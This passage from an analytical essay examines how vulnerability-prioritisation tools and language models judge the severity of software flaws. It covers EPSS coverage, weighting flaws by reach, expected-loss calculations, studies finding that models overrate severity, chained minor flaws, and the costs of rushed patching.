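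High coverage can also come from easy cases. The Cyentia Institute found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. A model can therefore do well partly by listing flaws that attackers have used for years, which a team could also find in CISA's catalogue. Predictions are most useful for new flaws that nobody has attacked yet, so evaluators should report coverage of those separately. Predictions also need to come early, since roughly half of real-world exploits happen before anyone has published a CVSS score, according to *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026).

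### Weighting flaws by how far they spread

Coverage gives a flaw that reaches one organisation in 5,000 the same weight as one that reaches one in five. Suppose attackers exploit 1,000 flaws. As in the Cyentia data, 500 are rare and reach 0.02% of organisations each, and 50 are widespread. Assume the widespread ones reach 20% each and the other 450 reach 1% each. Weighted coverage is the summed reach of the flaws a tool selects, divided by the summed reach of all 1,000.

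| The 200 flaws that the tool misses | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rare ones | 80% | 99.7% |
| A fifth of each group | 80% | 80% |
| All 50 widespread ones and 150 rare ones | 80% | 31% |

EPSS may be closer to the first row than the last, because it uses published exploit code and mentions on the web, and widespread attacks probably produce more of both. But we can't confirm this from its coverage figures. Reach is also an imperfect measure of harm, since one attack on a hospital could matter more than a thousand on small websites.

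An organisation can instead weigh each flaw by how much the organisation itself would lose if the flaw were exploited. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives a sample formula that scores three factors from 0 to 100 and averages them, with weights of 0.2 for severity, 0.4 for the importance of the affected system and 0.4 for the threat. The threat score can include the EPSS probability. However, expected loss is the probability of exploitation multiplied by the resulting loss, so averaging the two can rank flaws in the wrong order.

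Suppose flaw A scores 100 for severity and 100 for importance but has a 1% chance of exploitation, while flaw B scores 50 for both and has a 50% chance. The weighted average is 60.4 for A and 50 for B, so the team fixes A first. But if damage is proportional to severity times importance, B's expected loss is 12.5 times A's.

### How well AI judges severity

Until recently, the main problem with AI-written vulnerability reports was that many described flaws that didn't exist. Josh Aas (2026), who promotes safer programming languages, wrote in July that such reports now usually describe a real bug but are still often wrong about its severity or how easily attackers could exploit it.

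*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by the model's developer, Anthropic, compares the model's severity ratings with those of hired experts on 198 vulnerability reports. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%, so about four reports differed by two levels or more.

Those four could still matter more than all the others. A reviewer wastes some time if the model rates a minor flaw as critical, but a critical flaw rated as low may stay open for months. At the same rate, about 760 of the 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard would be off by at least two levels. The test also provided little evidence about underrated flaws, because Carlini and colleagues sent the experts the bugs that had seemed most severe.

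A larger check found much less agreement. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but the reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so they disagreed on at least 40%.

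Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own software, but they know best how people use it. Anthropic generally accepts their rating unless there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Ratings that put nine in ten findings in the top two levels are of little use for deciding what to fix first.

None of these figures measures recall. As of May, Anthropic's model had rated 16,817 findings as medium or low. If 1% of them were actually critical, about 170 critical flaws would be near the back of the queue. The company could estimate that share by having experts check a random sample of these findings as well as the ones rated more severe.

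### Tests of language models

Independent research also finds that models rate flaws too severely. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. With prompting alone, models gave the correct severity level for at most 49.6% of reports, only about ten percentage points better than always answering "medium". Depending on the model and prompt, 45 to 91% of scores were too high, and 5 to 42% of ratings were off by at least two levels. When the prompt included an example report, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

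Feng and colleagues explain that a high rating needs only one plausible way to cause harm, while a low rating requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, and reports rarely contain such evidence. People who write reports also tend to earn more for severe flaws, so they describe what a flaw might lead to.

The eight models are old, but the problem may persist in newer ones. In a follow-up, a frontier model assumed that an attacker could take over accounts, which the report never claimed. Its score fell from 6.1 to 4.2 when Feng and colleagues rewrote the report to separate the author's claims from the author's observations. They tried this on only four reports, and the two published severity ratings disagreed for three of them.

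Averaging over the parts of a score can make a model look better than it is. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had models score more than 31,000 published flaws. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about 79% of the individual CVSS questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would answer all eight questions correctly for only 15% of flaws. Errors probably cluster on the harder flaws, which would raise that figure, but a single wrong answer can change the severity level.

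Few studies test whether a model can decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues came closer in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, using a CISA scheme with four factors: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how much it could harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. The last factor is close to a measure of what is at stake. But they graded three small, older models by F1, which balances precision and recall and gives no extra weight to high-stakes flaws. They also set the correct answers for mission and wellbeing themselves, by assigning each imaginary organisation a low, medium or high level.

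A November review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), concludes that researchers have studied prioritisation less than severity scoring, although prioritisation is what would change the order of repairs. It recommends evaluating models on ranking and calibration, not accuracy alone, and comparing them with the methods that security teams already use. It also calls for a public benchmark in which models are trained on earlier flaws and tested on later ones.

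### When minor flaws combine

Rating flaws one at a time can fail even if every rating is correct, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Suppose each of three flaws would cause an organisation a loss of 1 unit on its own, but an attacker who used all three could cause a loss of 1,000. A judge that rates them separately puts all three at the bottom of the list. Yet fixing any one of them would prevent the loss of 1,000, and the other two would then be minor. The value of each repair depends on which other flaws remain, so no single score per flaw can be right both before and after one of them is fixed.

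AI may make attacks that combine minor flaws more common. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview can combine separate weaknesses into complete attacks. CVSS scores and past exploitation data may therefore understate the danger of minor flaws, since most of those scores and data date from when combining flaws took a skilled person.

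Defenders can't check every combination of minor flaws, because 100 flaws form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. They could start with the systems that matter most and ask which flaws an attacker could combine to reach them. They should also be careful about discarding minor findings early. Carlini and colleagues had a final AI agent filter out real but unimportant bugs, which saves reviewers' time but could remove a flaw that matters only in combination.

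### The cost of fixing too much

Maintainers don't have time to treat every flaw as urgent, even if ratings are unreliable and minor flaws can be dangerous. Anthropic reports that a high or critical flaw found by its model takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Hurried patches can also break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the US National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified messages in November. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Companies such as Apple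 and JPMorgan Chase blamed other outages that month on an internal update or a software bug, so the link to hurried patches is weaker in those cases.

A team that rushed out patches for every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would take this risk for about half of all published flaws. Empirical Security's *Performance* reports an efficiency of 5.1% for that rule from January to May 2026, so about 95% of the patches would be for flaws that nobody was seen exploiting in the following 30 days.

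An organisation should rush a patch only when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of rushing, including the risk of an outage. EPSS alone can't be used to calculate that loss, because it estimates the chance of an attack on anyone, not on a particular organisation. Suppose a successful attack would cost 10,000 units. A rushed patch takes 1 unit of staff time and has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage that costs 2,000 units, so it costs 3 units on average. The table compares two flaws, assuming that every attack succeeds and that the organisation is as likely a target as any other.

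| Flaw | EPSS probability | Organisations attacked if exploited | Chance of an attack on this one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Widespread | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 20 |

The organisation should rush the patch for the widespread flaw and patch the narrow one on its normal schedule. A cutoff of 0.1 on EPSS would lead it to do the opposite. The result changes for an organisation that attackers are likely to single out, such as a bank or an intelligence agency, because its chance of being attacked through even a narrow flaw may be far above average.

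Better triage of patches can't help with a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. Czarniak reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation is now minus seven days, so attacks tend to begin a week before the patch. Anthropic therefore also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. These can reduce the damage from flaws that the judge underrated and from those nobody has found yet.
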